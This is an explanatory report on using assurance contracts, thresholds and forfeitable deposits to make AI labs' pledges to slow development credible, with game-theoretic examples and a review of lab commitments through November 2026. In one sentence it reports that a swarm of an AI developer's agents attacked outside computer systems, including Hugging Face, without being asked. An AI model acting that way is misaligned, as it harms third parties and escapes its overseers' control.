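# Assurance contracts, bonds and escrowed penalties for AI restraint pledges

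## Why is it hard for rival AI developers to hold back, and what could a contract change?

A restraint pledge is a promise by an AI company to pause, delay or limit the speed of its AI development. It is harder to keep than a promise to test models or publish safety reports, because the company may lose ground to competitors that made no such promise. Pledges would matter most from frontier developers, or labs, the few companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In 2026 the heads of several labs supported slowing down, and more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition for an international way to do so. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, the signatories acknowledged that no lab could risk slowing down alone. But no lab has yet signed a pledge that takes effect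 when enough rivals sign, or one that costs money to break.

Contracts of both sorts exist in other fields. An assurance contract binds its signers only once a stated number or set of parties, the threshold, has signed. In a dominant assurance contract, the sponsor also pays a refund bonus to everyone who signed if the threshold is not met. A forfeitable deposit is money or other assets that a signer hands over in advance and loses if it breaks the pledge. A third party holds the deposit in escrow, meaning it may release the assets only on agreed conditions.

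The choice among these tools depends on why the labs fail to hold back now. There are two explanations, and a small example with four labs can distinguish them.

### Stopping for danger and stopping for rivals

Many AI companies already have policies that mention pausing, but most of these policies are triggered by what the company's own models can do. A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, calls them if-then commitments. If a model has a certain dangerous capability, the company will delay deployment or development until certain safeguards are in place. The primer's main example is a model that could coach a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. A developer that cannot stop users from getting such advice, or thieves from taking the model, should not deploy the model or even store it.

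A commitment conditional on rivals is triggered by what other labs do, not by a test result. Anthropic stated in 2026, in a passage that Lawfare quotes, that it would expect to slow or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same.

People confuse if-then commitments with assurance contracts partly because an if-then commitment can also depend on what rivals do. The Carnegie primer suggests that early voluntary commitments include an "escape clause", under which a company may stop complying if a developer outside the scheme is close to building more capable models. A lab with an escape clause is bound from the start and may leave if a rival gets that close, whereas a lab that signs an assurance contract is not bound until enough rivals have joined. The lab with the escape clause therefore takes the risk of going first, and if nobody else has a say, it also decides for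 itself when the clause applies.

The if-then commitments on record were loose. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded twelve companies on whether they had a clear policy of halting development when safeguards fall short. The best four scored 50%, and the other eight scored 25% or below.

One proposal combines the two triggers. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes a "mutual auditor" with whom each lab would sign a separate contract. A lab would pause certain work if the auditor reported that the lab's own model, or another developer's, had failed a set of safety evaluations. One failure would then pause every participating lab. This addresses a weakness of ordinary if-then commitments, which can force a careful lab to stop when its competitors have no reason to.

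### Four labs, and a reason to race

Suppose that four equal labs each choose once whether to restrain or race. Each lab that restrains lowers a risk that all four share, which is worth 10 to every lab, including itself. But the restraining lab also loses 25 through setbacks such as late products and customers who go elsewhere. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real values.

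| Other labs that restrain | Payoff if this lab restrains | Payoff if this lab races | Extra from racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 − 25 = −15 | 0 | 15 |
| 1 | 20 − 25 = −5 | 10 | 15 |
| 2 | 30 − 25 = 5 | 20 | 15 |
| 3 | 40 − 25 = 15 | 30 | 15 |

If *k* other labs hold back, a lab gets 10(*k* + 1) − 25 by joining them and 10*k* by racing, so racing is always better by 15. A lab that holds back gives up 25 to produce a benefit of 40, of which it gets 10 and its competitors get 30. All four labs therefore race and end with 0 each, although each would have had 15 if all had held back.

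This is a prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed at the RAND Corporation in 1950. The name comes from a story about two arrested partners. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both confess than if both keep quiet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* defines the two-player game by the order of its payoffs, from best to worst: cheating alone, cooperating together, cheating together and cooperating alone. With four labs, the matching payoffs are 30, 15, 0 and −15.

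The lab that collects 30 while the other three restrain is a free rider, because it benefits from their restraint without restraining itself. In the textbook case someone declines to help pay for street lighting, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* also covers cases in which contributing means holding back, as when firms limit pollution. One free rider in the example gains 15 and reduces the payoff of each of the other three by 10, so the group's total drops from 60 to 45. The three that restrain still get 5 each, which is better than the 0 they would get in an all-out race. If only two labs restrained, each would lose 5, so a deal in this example could be worth having with three labs but not with two.

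The weakest assumption in the example is that restraint costs a lab 25 however many others stop. Much of that cost is ground lost to rivals, which should vanish if all four labs stop together, but some of the cost would remain. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic alone entered agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many of them lasting years. Labs would presumably still have to pay such bills during a pause, even if every rival paused too. The size of the remaining cost matters because the extra payoff from racing is the cost of restraint minus 10. If the cost fell below 10 once the other three labs had stopped, the fourth would have no reason to race.

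### Four labs, and only doubt

The second version of the example removes the temptation altogether. Restraint still costs each lab 25, but now each lab gets a benefit of 40 if all four restrain and nothing otherwise, because one racing lab is enough to cause the danger.

If all four labs restrain, each gets 40 − 25 = 15, the same as before. A lab that races while the others restrain drops from 15 to 0, so no lab wants to do so. But a lab that restrains while any other lab races loses 25 and gets nothing in return, so if the others are racing, it does better to race too. The game therefore has two equilibria, or outcomes in which no lab gains by changing only its own choice. All four labs restrain in the first and race in the second, and they all prefer the first.

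Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a passage in Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. It is also called an assurance game, and the labs lack only assurance that the others will restrain. Restraint is worthwhile for a lab if the chance that all three rivals restrain, times 40, exceeds 25, so the chance must be above 62.5%. If the rivals decide independently, the lab has to be about 86% sure of each one. With ten labs instead of four, the figure rises to about 95%. If each of three rivals is only 50% likely to restrain, the chance that all do is one in eight and restraint yields 20 less than racing on average, so four labs can end up racing even when they all want the same outcome and know it.

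The difference between the two versions is clear if the labs move one at a time, publicly and irreversibly. In the stag hunt, this solves the problem. Once three labs have restrained, the last does too, because 15 beats 0. The earlier labs can foresee this, so they restrain as well. In the prisoner's dilemma, moving in turn achieves nothing, because the last lab gains an extra 15 by racing. The third lab expects this and races too, and the first two follow the same reasoning. David Hume described a two-person version of this failure in the eighteenth century, in which two farmers would both gain by helping with each other's harvest but both lose their crops because neither trusts the other to return the favour.

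### Which game are the labs playing?

Public discussion mostly assumes the prisoner's dilemma. Several recent papers dispute that, and their disagreement comes down to payoffs.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, start from a standard two-player prisoner's dilemma. Racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, mutual racing 2 and restraining alone 0. They then cut the value of mutual racing to 1, because a race makes catastrophe more likely, and the value of racing alone to 3, because a lead in AI may not bring lasting dominance. Racing against a restrained rival now gains nothing, and they conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. It is no longer strictly dominant, but on these numbers it is still never worse than restraint and is better if the rival races. That makes the game a weak prisoner's dilemma under the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia's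 entry. If racing alone were worth slightly less, the game would be a stag hunt. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that states racing to build superintelligence are in a stag hunt, because the risks of war, loss of control and concentrated power at home are grave enough that each state would rather hold back if it trusted the other to do so.

Both papers are mainly about governments, and they argue for their payoffs instead of measuring them. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead models two companies that care only about profit and choose how fast to develop, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Once the leading firm gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint restraint is not. If it is high, keeping development in step with safety is an equilibrium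 and all-out racing is not. At intermediate risk, both racing and restraint are equilibria, which is close to a stag hunt. In one example with intermediate risk, the leading firm slows down while its rival keeps racing, and the leader ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced from the start. If the rival had slowed down in response, the same slowdown would have led to lasting safety.

Their model also suggests that trust alone may not be enough to sustain restraint. If firms can hide their internal progress for a while before release, a firm that cheats can build up a lead before its rival responds. This secrecy can create a temptation to cheat where there was none, and in the middle range restraint survives only if that period is short enough.

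Nobody knows which range the real labs are in, and they may not all be in the same one. A lab that rates the danger highly could see a stag hunt, in which it prefers to hold back if the others do, while a more optimistic competitor sees a prize worth racing for. In the all-or-nothing version, a single optimistic lab is enough to make restraint fail, because the others will expect it to race and will race too. It seems wise to design contracts for both games.

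### What each tool could fix

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then all at OpenAI, lists five things that help companies cooperate on safety. Two of them are low "exposure" (a company loses little if it cooperates and the others do not) and low "advantage" (it gains little by cheating on others who cooperate). High exposure and high advantage are therefore obstacles to restraint. In the prisoner's dilemma version of the example, a lab loses 15 if it restrains alone and gains 15 if it cheats on a lab that restrains. In the stag hunt version, it loses 25 if it restrains alone but gains nothing by cheating.

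An assurance contract removes the risk of holding back alone, because no lab has to hold back until the others have signed. That is enough in the stag hunt, where each of the four labs wants to keep its word once all have signed. In the prisoner's dilemma, every signer can still gain 15 by breaking the contract on the day it takes effect. Each knows the others can too, so the signatures give little assurance without a penalty for breach. A sure penalty of more than 15 would make keeping the pledge the better choice.

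A penalty without a threshold has the opposite fault, because no sensible board would agree to it. A lab that put down a deposit before its rivals had committed would have to either hold back alone, for a payoff of −15, or forfeit its money. If labs are in a prisoner's dilemma, they therefore need a pledge and a deposit that both take effect only when enough rivals have signed.

The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on free riding points out that penalties replace one free rider problem with a milder one, because someone has to pay for monitoring and punishment that willing cooperators would not need. *The Manhattan Trap* adds that the strength of a commitment has to match the stakes, and doubts that any realistic commitment between states could be strong enough when a state believes its survival is in question. Companies compete for smaller stakes, but the sums are still very large, and a deposit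 that is small compared with the gain from cheating would not change their behavior.

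## What have AI developers promised so far, and what does it cost to break a promise?

AI companies have made public safety promises since 2023, and by September 2026 the heads of rival labs had agreed in public that development should slow. A promise comes closer to an assurance contract with a deposit if it limits the speed of development, depends on what rivals do, and makes the company pay a penalty for breaking it. As of early December 2026, none of the promises includes such a penalty.

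### Promises to governments in 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, label AI-generated content and publicly report what their models can and cannot do. They also promised to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run.

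Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the sixteen companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from the commitments. A company scored 1 on an indicator if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had kept that part of the promise, and 0 otherwise.

The sixteen companies scored 53% on average, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, took the top six places, each scoring at least 60%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and eleven scored zero.

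These scores measure disclosure as well as conduct, so the missing 47% is not a rate of broken promises. A company might guard its weights well without disclosing how, and some of the sixteen largely do not develop models at all. Nobody outside the companies can determine that rate, because the White House set up no way to monitor the commitments.

None of the 30 indicators concerns speed, so a company could have scored 100% while developing new models as fast as possible. Each company's promise also applied from the day it signed, whether or not its rivals had joined.

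The next round of promises did include a condition for stopping. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework defining the level at which it would consider a model's risks intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below that level.

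The companies had until the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, to publish their frameworks. Those that missed the deadline paid no penalty. Twelve of the twenty had published by the time *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* graded them later that year and found their halting policies loose. Each company also wrote its own definition of intolerable risk and decided for itself whether a model had reached it. The Seoul commitments could therefore slow a company in principle, but only in response to danger from its own models.

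### Anthropic drops its promise to stop alone

Anthropic had already gone further before the Seoul summit. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, it promised to pause the training of more powerful models whenever its safety measures fell behind what those models required, whether or not any rival paused too.

Anthropic dropped that unilateral commitment in February 2026. It argued that if one developer paused to add safeguards while others continued without strong ones, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. It now separates the steps it will take alone from those it thinks the whole industry should take. Critics dispute the argument, but it follows the same logic as the four-lab example, where a lab that restrains alone ends up with −15 while each of its rivals gains 10.

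Anthropic rewrote the document that contained its promise, so strictly speaking it did not break the promise. Any company can do this with a policy it alone controls. A contract with other parties would be harder to escape, because they would have to agree to the change.

In June 2026, Anthropic said it would expect to slow or pause if others near the frontier verifiably did. This is the closest any lab has come to the condition in an assurance contract, but Anthropic did not say which developers or how many of them would have to act, how long it would pause, or what would count as verification. The word "expect" also makes the statement a forecast, so Anthropic would not break a commitment if every other lab paused and it did not.

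If each lab waits for the others to slow down verifiably before it slows down, none of them will. An assurance contract avoids this because the labs can all sign first and then start restraining themselves on the same day.

### Rivals agree to slow down

*Pacing the Frontier*, a statement from July 2026, has 1,171 signers who work at frontier AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The statement says the world lacks the tools to deliberately set the pace of AI development across the whole frontier, and its signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

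The statement is a request and commits neither the signers nor their employers to anything. John Schulman, a signer and the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, went further in a personal comment, saying he would like labs to start designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily, even before the government gets involved.

On September 12, Amodei (2026) took up the statement's theme in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei thought an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could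 greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time well.

The essay proposes a three-step plan. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, which is to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. The second step would limit the rate of progress, but Amodei made no unilateral promise to do so. Companies in democratic countries would have to set the limits together, with government help where the law makes coordination difficult. The third step would be to seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. Amodei also said that pacing does not mean halting model training.

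Berkowitz (2026) recounted in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that three rivals responded within hours. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), wrote that "Dario is right." OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed on the need to pace frontier development. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but thought the details needed working through. None of them said how fast to go, when to start or how many rivals would have to join. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear whether they even agreed on what "slow" meant.

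How much the other labs can infer from such an endorsement depends on which game they are playing. In the stag hunt version of the example, a lab that intends to race gets 0 whatever its rivals do, so it has nothing to gain by misleading them. An endorsement is then fairly believable, and it could help the labs reach the 86% confidence in each rival that restraint requires. In the prisoner's dilemma, a lab that races gains 10 for every rival that restrains, so a lab that planned to cheat would have a good reason to praise restraint loudly. Nobody knows which game the real labs are in, so it is unclear how much they can infer from what was said that Saturday.

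Altman announced one decision with a possible cost. He said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. This delayed one way of raising money but did not directly slow the development of any model. By the end of the month, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised President Donald Trump on AI, responded to the chief executives' proposal by daring OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they did not, their proposal was just a bid for regulation that would favor them, or an election-season stunt. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asked whether the AI industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all, and pointed out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race at the time.

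Sacks was partly right about what the labs could do alone. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Altman himself said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. But he specifically promised to follow Anthropic in admitting outside evaluators. A lab can do that without falling far behind its competitors, but it would bear the full competitive loss if it slowed down alone.

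Competition with China also limits how long American labs can slow down. Amodei wrote that democracies can slow down only by the length of their companies' lead over those in authoritarian states, because otherwise Chinese projects would pull ahead. If that lead is only a few months, a pledge among American labs could satisfy every signer and still last only that long.

### The White House Accord

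On September 29, seventeen days after the essay, Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips the others use.

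The text itself carries the title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", and webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduced much of it. Each company is to set up four layers of controls and audits:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release, with attention to cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems;
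- an internal team that makes sure these controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of them and sees that problems are fixed.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards as models improve. They accepted that turning the four layers into law "over time" might make sense, and committed to the controls whether or not that happens.

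The Accord doesn't limit the pace of AI development, although several signers had called for a slower pace that same month. A company that meets all four requirements can train its next model as soon as it likes. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) found no mention of any consequence for a company that fails to comply. Companies appear free to choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private. If so, the Accord has the same flaw that Wang and colleagues found in the 2023 commitments, which they recommended fixing with public verification.

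Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. The administration has several arguments for not going beyond a moral commitment. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and vowed not to stifle a technology that he expects to eclipse the Industrial Revolution. Sacks said that the companies were now accepting responsibility for safety. The White House also does not want to lose the American lead over China. Huang, seated beside Trump, argued that safety is how a company earns trust, which implies that the market already gives companies a reason to act safely.

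One reasonable argument for voluntary rules is that companies can try different methods and concentrate on more than legal risk. Wang and colleagues acknowledged this even though their findings were critical. Voluntary rules may work well enough for audits and board committees, which cost a large company little. They work less well for restraint, where the reward for breaking a promise is much larger. Amodei signed the Accord but told reporters it was only "a start".

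The signing ceremony did solve one problem that a restraint pledge would face. Six competitors signed the same text on the same day, so none had to go first. An assurance contract solves this problem by taking effect only once enough parties have signed. A president who can gather all the competitors may not need such a contract to get their signatures, but keeping the labs to their word afterwards is a separate problem.

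### Fourteen days

The first promise to include a numerical speed limit came on November 30, in Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The essay proposed that legislation on frontier AI include "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". These would make a company wait between finishing a model's training and using it to build better models. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic itself will wait only 14.

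The longer period is a proposal for legislation (Parekh 2026, in *AI*), and Anthropic has not promised to observe it alone. The difference of 46 to 76 days gives only a rough idea of how much further Anthropic might go if its rivals had to do the same, because a company may support a law without being willing to sign a contract with the same terms.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quoted the pledge in full and called it hopelessly inadequate. Häggström optimistically assumed that there would be six more generations of Anthropic's models between the start of runaway self-improvement and a critical level of capability. Six waits of 14 days would add up to twelve weeks. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to about 12 to 18 months, much closer to the extra year or two that Amodei had hoped for in September.

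Even twelve weeks may overstate what Anthropic gives up, because during each wait it can keep using its previous model for the same research and loses only the extra help the new model would have provided. The wait also covers only models that advance the frontier and only research meant to improve capabilities, and Anthropic will presumably decide which models and research qualify. Amodei did, however, present the wait as an experiment and a small first step, and said that Anthropic might lengthen it.

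Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that the company wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how well it behaves as its developers intend. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay is the best evidence so far that a lab will accept some delay without waiting for its rivals. But Anthropic announced it after deciding on it, and can resume whenever it is satisfied.

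Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, according to Parekh, which does not suggest that investors expected the 14 days and six weeks to cost the company much. One morning's trading is weak evidence, though, especially for shares that had fallen below their issue price the week before.

### What does a broken promise cost?

None of these promises is backed by a fine or a deposit. A company that breaks one could still suffer, most likely through damage to its reputation or tougher regulation.

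Amodei described how a lab can benefit from a reputation for good behavior. Many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asked recruits to tell the companies they had turned down why. He wrote that those companies then almost always took more interest in the practice. A lab that breaks its word should suffer in the same way, since recruits could leave or go elsewhere, but it is unclear how much. Anthropic dropped its best-known safety promise in February 2026, and in September Karpf described it as winning the race, with two profitable quarters in a row. Anthropic might have done even better if it had kept the promise, but any loss was evidently not crippling.

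The threat of regulation has a different weakness. Berkowitz suggested that public support for safety might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. If one of the four labs in the prisoner's dilemma breaks a voluntary pledge, the government might respond by forcing all four to restrain themselves. The cheat would then collect 30 until the law took effect and 15 afterwards. It would have collected 15 throughout by keeping its word, so the threat of such a law does not deter it. A harsher law, such as the ban on the most advanced AI that Senator Bernie Sanders has sought, might deter it. But a ban would hit the three honest labs just as hard, and the cheat would bear only its own share of the damage it caused.

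A forfeited deposit, by contrast, falls on the lab that broke the pledge. The table shows what else is missing from each promise.

| Promise | Limit on speed | Condition on rivals | Missing, besides a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | None | None | Any restraint, and any monitoring |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Stop if a model's risks are intolerable | None | A shared definition of intolerable risk |
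| Anthropic's scaling policy, 2023 to February 2026 | Pause if safeguards fall behind | None | Protection against rivals that carry on |
| Anthropic's statement, June 2026 | Slow or pause, for no stated time | Others near the frontier verifiably do so | A firm commitment, a list of rivals and a duration |
| Chief executives' endorsements, September 2026 | A slower pace, with no figure | Coordination, with no stated number | Nearly all the terms |
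| White House Accord, September 2026 | None | None | Any restraint, and public findings |
| Anthropic's waiting period, November 2026 | 14 days per frontier model | None | A longer wait that applies if rivals join |

The last row suggests what a first contract might look like. Anthropic has named a measure it can carry out, a short period it will accept alone and a longer one it wants for everyone. It could promise to wait 14 days whatever other labs do, and 60 days once OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had signed the same promise. No lab has made such an offer.

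## How does a pledge that binds only once enough rivals join work?

After the July 2026 petition for a way to slow AI development, Fortune (2026) reported that the labs wanted neutral, government-backed guidance that would hold every company to the same rules at the same time. An assurance contract could set common rules and a starting date without a government, but somebody would still have to verify the slowdown.

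Such a contract has four steps:

1. A sponsor, which could be a lab, a nonprofit or a government, publishes the terms: what signers must do and for how long, how many labs must sign, and by what date.
2. Labs sign. A signature commits a lab to restrain itself if the threshold is met, but until then the lab may carry on as before.
3. Someone the labs trust counts the signatures.
4. If enough labs have signed, the pledge binds all of them from the same day. If too few have signed by the deadline, it lapses and nobody owes anything.

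Fundraisers use the same steps with money. Marginal Revolution's *Assurance Contracts* (2005) describes Fundable, a website that held contributions in escrow and returned them all unless the group reached its goal. Lee (2012), in *Gaining Assurances*, lists the discount sites Groupon and LivingSocial as businesses that use conditional money-back guarantees. Contributors have already paid when a fundraiser reaches its goal, so they cannot back out. A lab, however, has only promised to restrain itself and could still break its word. A deposit is meant to solve this problem. For now, we assume that every lab that signs also complies.

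### Where the idea comes from

The philosopher David Schmidtz distinguished two reasons why people fail to pay for things that benefit everyone. Some free ride because they expect others to pay enough anyway. Others would pay, but they expect the project to fall short and don't want to waste their money. Schmidtz called this second reason the assurance problem. *Public Goods and the Justification for the State* recounts his solution, a contract that would give donors to an AIDS research project a sort of money-back guarantee.

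Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, illustrates the difference with a town that needs a dike to stop a flood. If everyone helps to build it, each person gains 900. Someone who stays at home while the others build gains 950, and someone who builds while the others stay at home loses 100. If the mayor announces that work will start only if enough people turn up, nobody risks losing 100, but someone who stays at home while the others build still gains 950. If work instead starts only when everyone in town agrees to help, nobody can gain 950 by staying at home. Each person gains 900 if all agree and nothing otherwise.

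*Provision of Public Goods* (Bagnoli and Lipman, 1989) proves a more general result about neighbors who want a streetlight. Each neighbor offers any amount of money. If the offers cover the cost, a collector buys the light, and otherwise everyone gets a refund. Suppose the light costs 1 and two neighbors each value it at 0.6. It is an equilibrium for both to offer nothing and the light not to be bought, because neither would gain by paying the full cost alone.

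Bagnoli and Lipman argue that this equilibrium depends on implausible beliefs. No sensible neighbor offers more than 0.6, so an offer below 0.4 can never be enough to get the light. A slightly higher offer might be enough, and it costs nothing if it fails. Once both neighbors rule out pointless offers, they buy the light in every equilibrium that remains.

Bagnoli and Lipman's proof assumes that each neighbor knows how much the light is worth to the others. They warn that without this knowledge people may offer too little, since each weighs a smaller payment against a greater risk of failure. Labs know much less than these neighbors do about how much their rivals value restraint.

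### Four signatures or three?

In the prisoner's dilemma version of the four-lab example, each lab that restrains itself gives up 25 and produces a benefit of 10 for every lab. If labs that have not signed keep racing, an assurance contract changes the payoffs to those below.

| Other labs that sign | Threshold of four: sign | Threshold of four: refuse | Threshold of three: sign | Threshold of three: refuse |
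|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | 15 | 0 | 15 | 30 |

With a threshold of four, no lab can benefit from the others' restraint without signing. Signing yields 15 if the other three sign and 0 if they don't, while refusing always yields 0, so signing never leaves a lab worse off. The payoffs are the same in the stag hunt version, where restraint works only if all four labs join. A lab could therefore decide to sign without knowing which game it is in.

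A lab that expects a rival to refuse has no particular reason to sign, because its signature would change nothing. If two or more labs refuse for this reason, none of them can improve matters by signing alone, so the failure is an equilibrium. Tabarrok points out that even a small cost of signing strengthens the effect of this pessimism. For a lab, the cost might be legal work or awkward questions from investors. If the cost is 1, signing is worthwhile only if the chance that all three rivals sign is above one in 15, or about 7%. That is still far below the 62.5% that a lab in the stag hunt needed for restraint to make sense without a contract. A refund bonus for signers of a failed contract could remove the remaining doubt.

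With a threshold of three, each lab would prefer that the other three sign without it. If exactly two others sign, a lab's signature decides whether the threshold is reached, and the lab gets 5 by signing instead of 0. But if all three others sign, it gets 30 by refusing and only 15 by signing. The contract can therefore succeed with exactly three signers, but the payoffs don't determine which three. If the labs decide simultaneously and all follow the same strategy, the only equilibrium in which the contract can take effect is for each lab to sign with a probability of one half. At least three then sign only 31% of the time, and the average payoff is 3.75 per lab.

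Having labs sign publicly, one at a time, helps a contract that needs all four labs, just as moving in turn helps in the stag hunt. It does not help in the same way when the contract needs only three. Once one lab irrevocably rules itself out, the contract needs all three of the others, so they sign and the lab that refused collects 30. The labs would then compete to be the first to refuse.

### Why small coalitions tend to form

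Three is also the smallest number of labs that can benefit from restraint, since *k* restraining labs get 10*k* − 25 each. A group of three can hold together without a formal threshold, provided its members restrain only while it benefits them. If one of the three leaves, the other two would lose 5 each by continuing, so they stop, and the lab that left gets 0 instead of 5. If one of four leaves, the other three continue and the lab that left gets 30 instead of 15, so the group shrinks to three.

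This matters much more when there are many parties. With 40 labs and the same payoffs, the stable group would still have three members. Those three would get 5 each and the other 37 would get 30 each. If all 40 held back, each would get 375. The coalition would achieve less than 8% of the possible gain, compared with 75% when there are four labs.

Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, came to a similar conclusion about environmental treaties, which no third party can enforce. In both of Barrett's models, when many countries shared the resource, a treaty could do little to improve on what they would do without cooperating. The result is less discouraging for AI because there are only a handful of frontier developers.

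A formal threshold can make a larger group stable because it increases the number of members whose withdrawal would stop the agreement from binding. Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice, in *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties*, modeled countries that choose a threshold before deciding whether to join. They found that countries have reason to bind themselves with a threshold, which could explain why most environmental treaties contain one. In the four-lab example, a contract that succeeds attracts exactly as many signers as it requires, so a sponsor that wants four labs to sign should set the threshold at four.

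It is hard to convince the labs that the sponsor will not settle for fewer than four signatories. If a four-lab contract fails because one lab refused, the other three can still gain 5 each by signing a new contract among themselves. A lab that expects this will refuse the four-lab contract and collect 30. In the stag hunt, no lab has this reason to refuse, because restraint by only three labs benefits no one.

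### What happens in the laboratory

Economists have tested refunds and thresholds with small groups of volunteers. Li, Liu and Swallow (2021), in *Assurance Contracts to Support Multi-Unit Threshold Public Goods*, note that earlier research linked money-back guarantees with higher contributions. Experiments on minimum participation rules are closer to a restraint pledge, because members commit to act instead of choosing how much money to offer.

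Gerber, Neitzel and Wichardt (2012), in *Minimum Participation Rules for the Provision of Public Goods*, ran an experiment with payoffs four-fifths the size of those in the four-lab example. They put 196 students in Hamburg into groups of four that stayed together for ten rounds. In each round, every student had 20 units of money, and each unit contributed to a common fund paid 0.4 units to every member of the group. Contributing all 20 therefore gave each member 8. If enough students agreed to join, the computer automatically took the full contribution from those who had joined, so none of them could cheat.

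Each group played under one of three rules. The last column shows the students' average gains converted to the scale of the four-lab example, where the maximum is 15.

| Rule | Took effect | With four members | With three members | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four must join | 57% | 57% | 0% | 10.2 |
| At least three must join | 44% | 9% | 35% | 7.0 |
| All four, or three on a second try | 53% | 35% | 18% | 9.3 |

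The three-member rule took effect less often than the unanimity rule, even though its threshold was lower. That difference was not statistically significant, but contributions were also lower, and that difference was significant. Students were less willing to join under the three-member rule, presumably because each hoped that enough others would. Those who stayed out earned slightly less on average than students who played under the unanimity rule.

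The compromise offered as a second try seems to have weakened the first. With a second try available, 35% of rounds ended with four members, compared with 57% without one, although the evidence for this difference is weak. After a failed first attempt, groups formed coalitions less often than groups that had played under the three-member rule from the start. Gerber and colleagues suggest that students took the failure as a sign that somebody meant to free ride. If labs react the same way, a sponsor should not announce a fallback in advance.

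Unanimity still failed in 43% of rounds, even though joining carried almost no risk. It did much better in an experiment by McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund (2011), described in *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*. They divided 72 people into groups of six, and each group played 20 rounds. At the start of every round, the group voted on a threshold. Players then had 60 seconds to join or refuse, and could not change their choice. They could see how many others had joined, refused or not yet decided.

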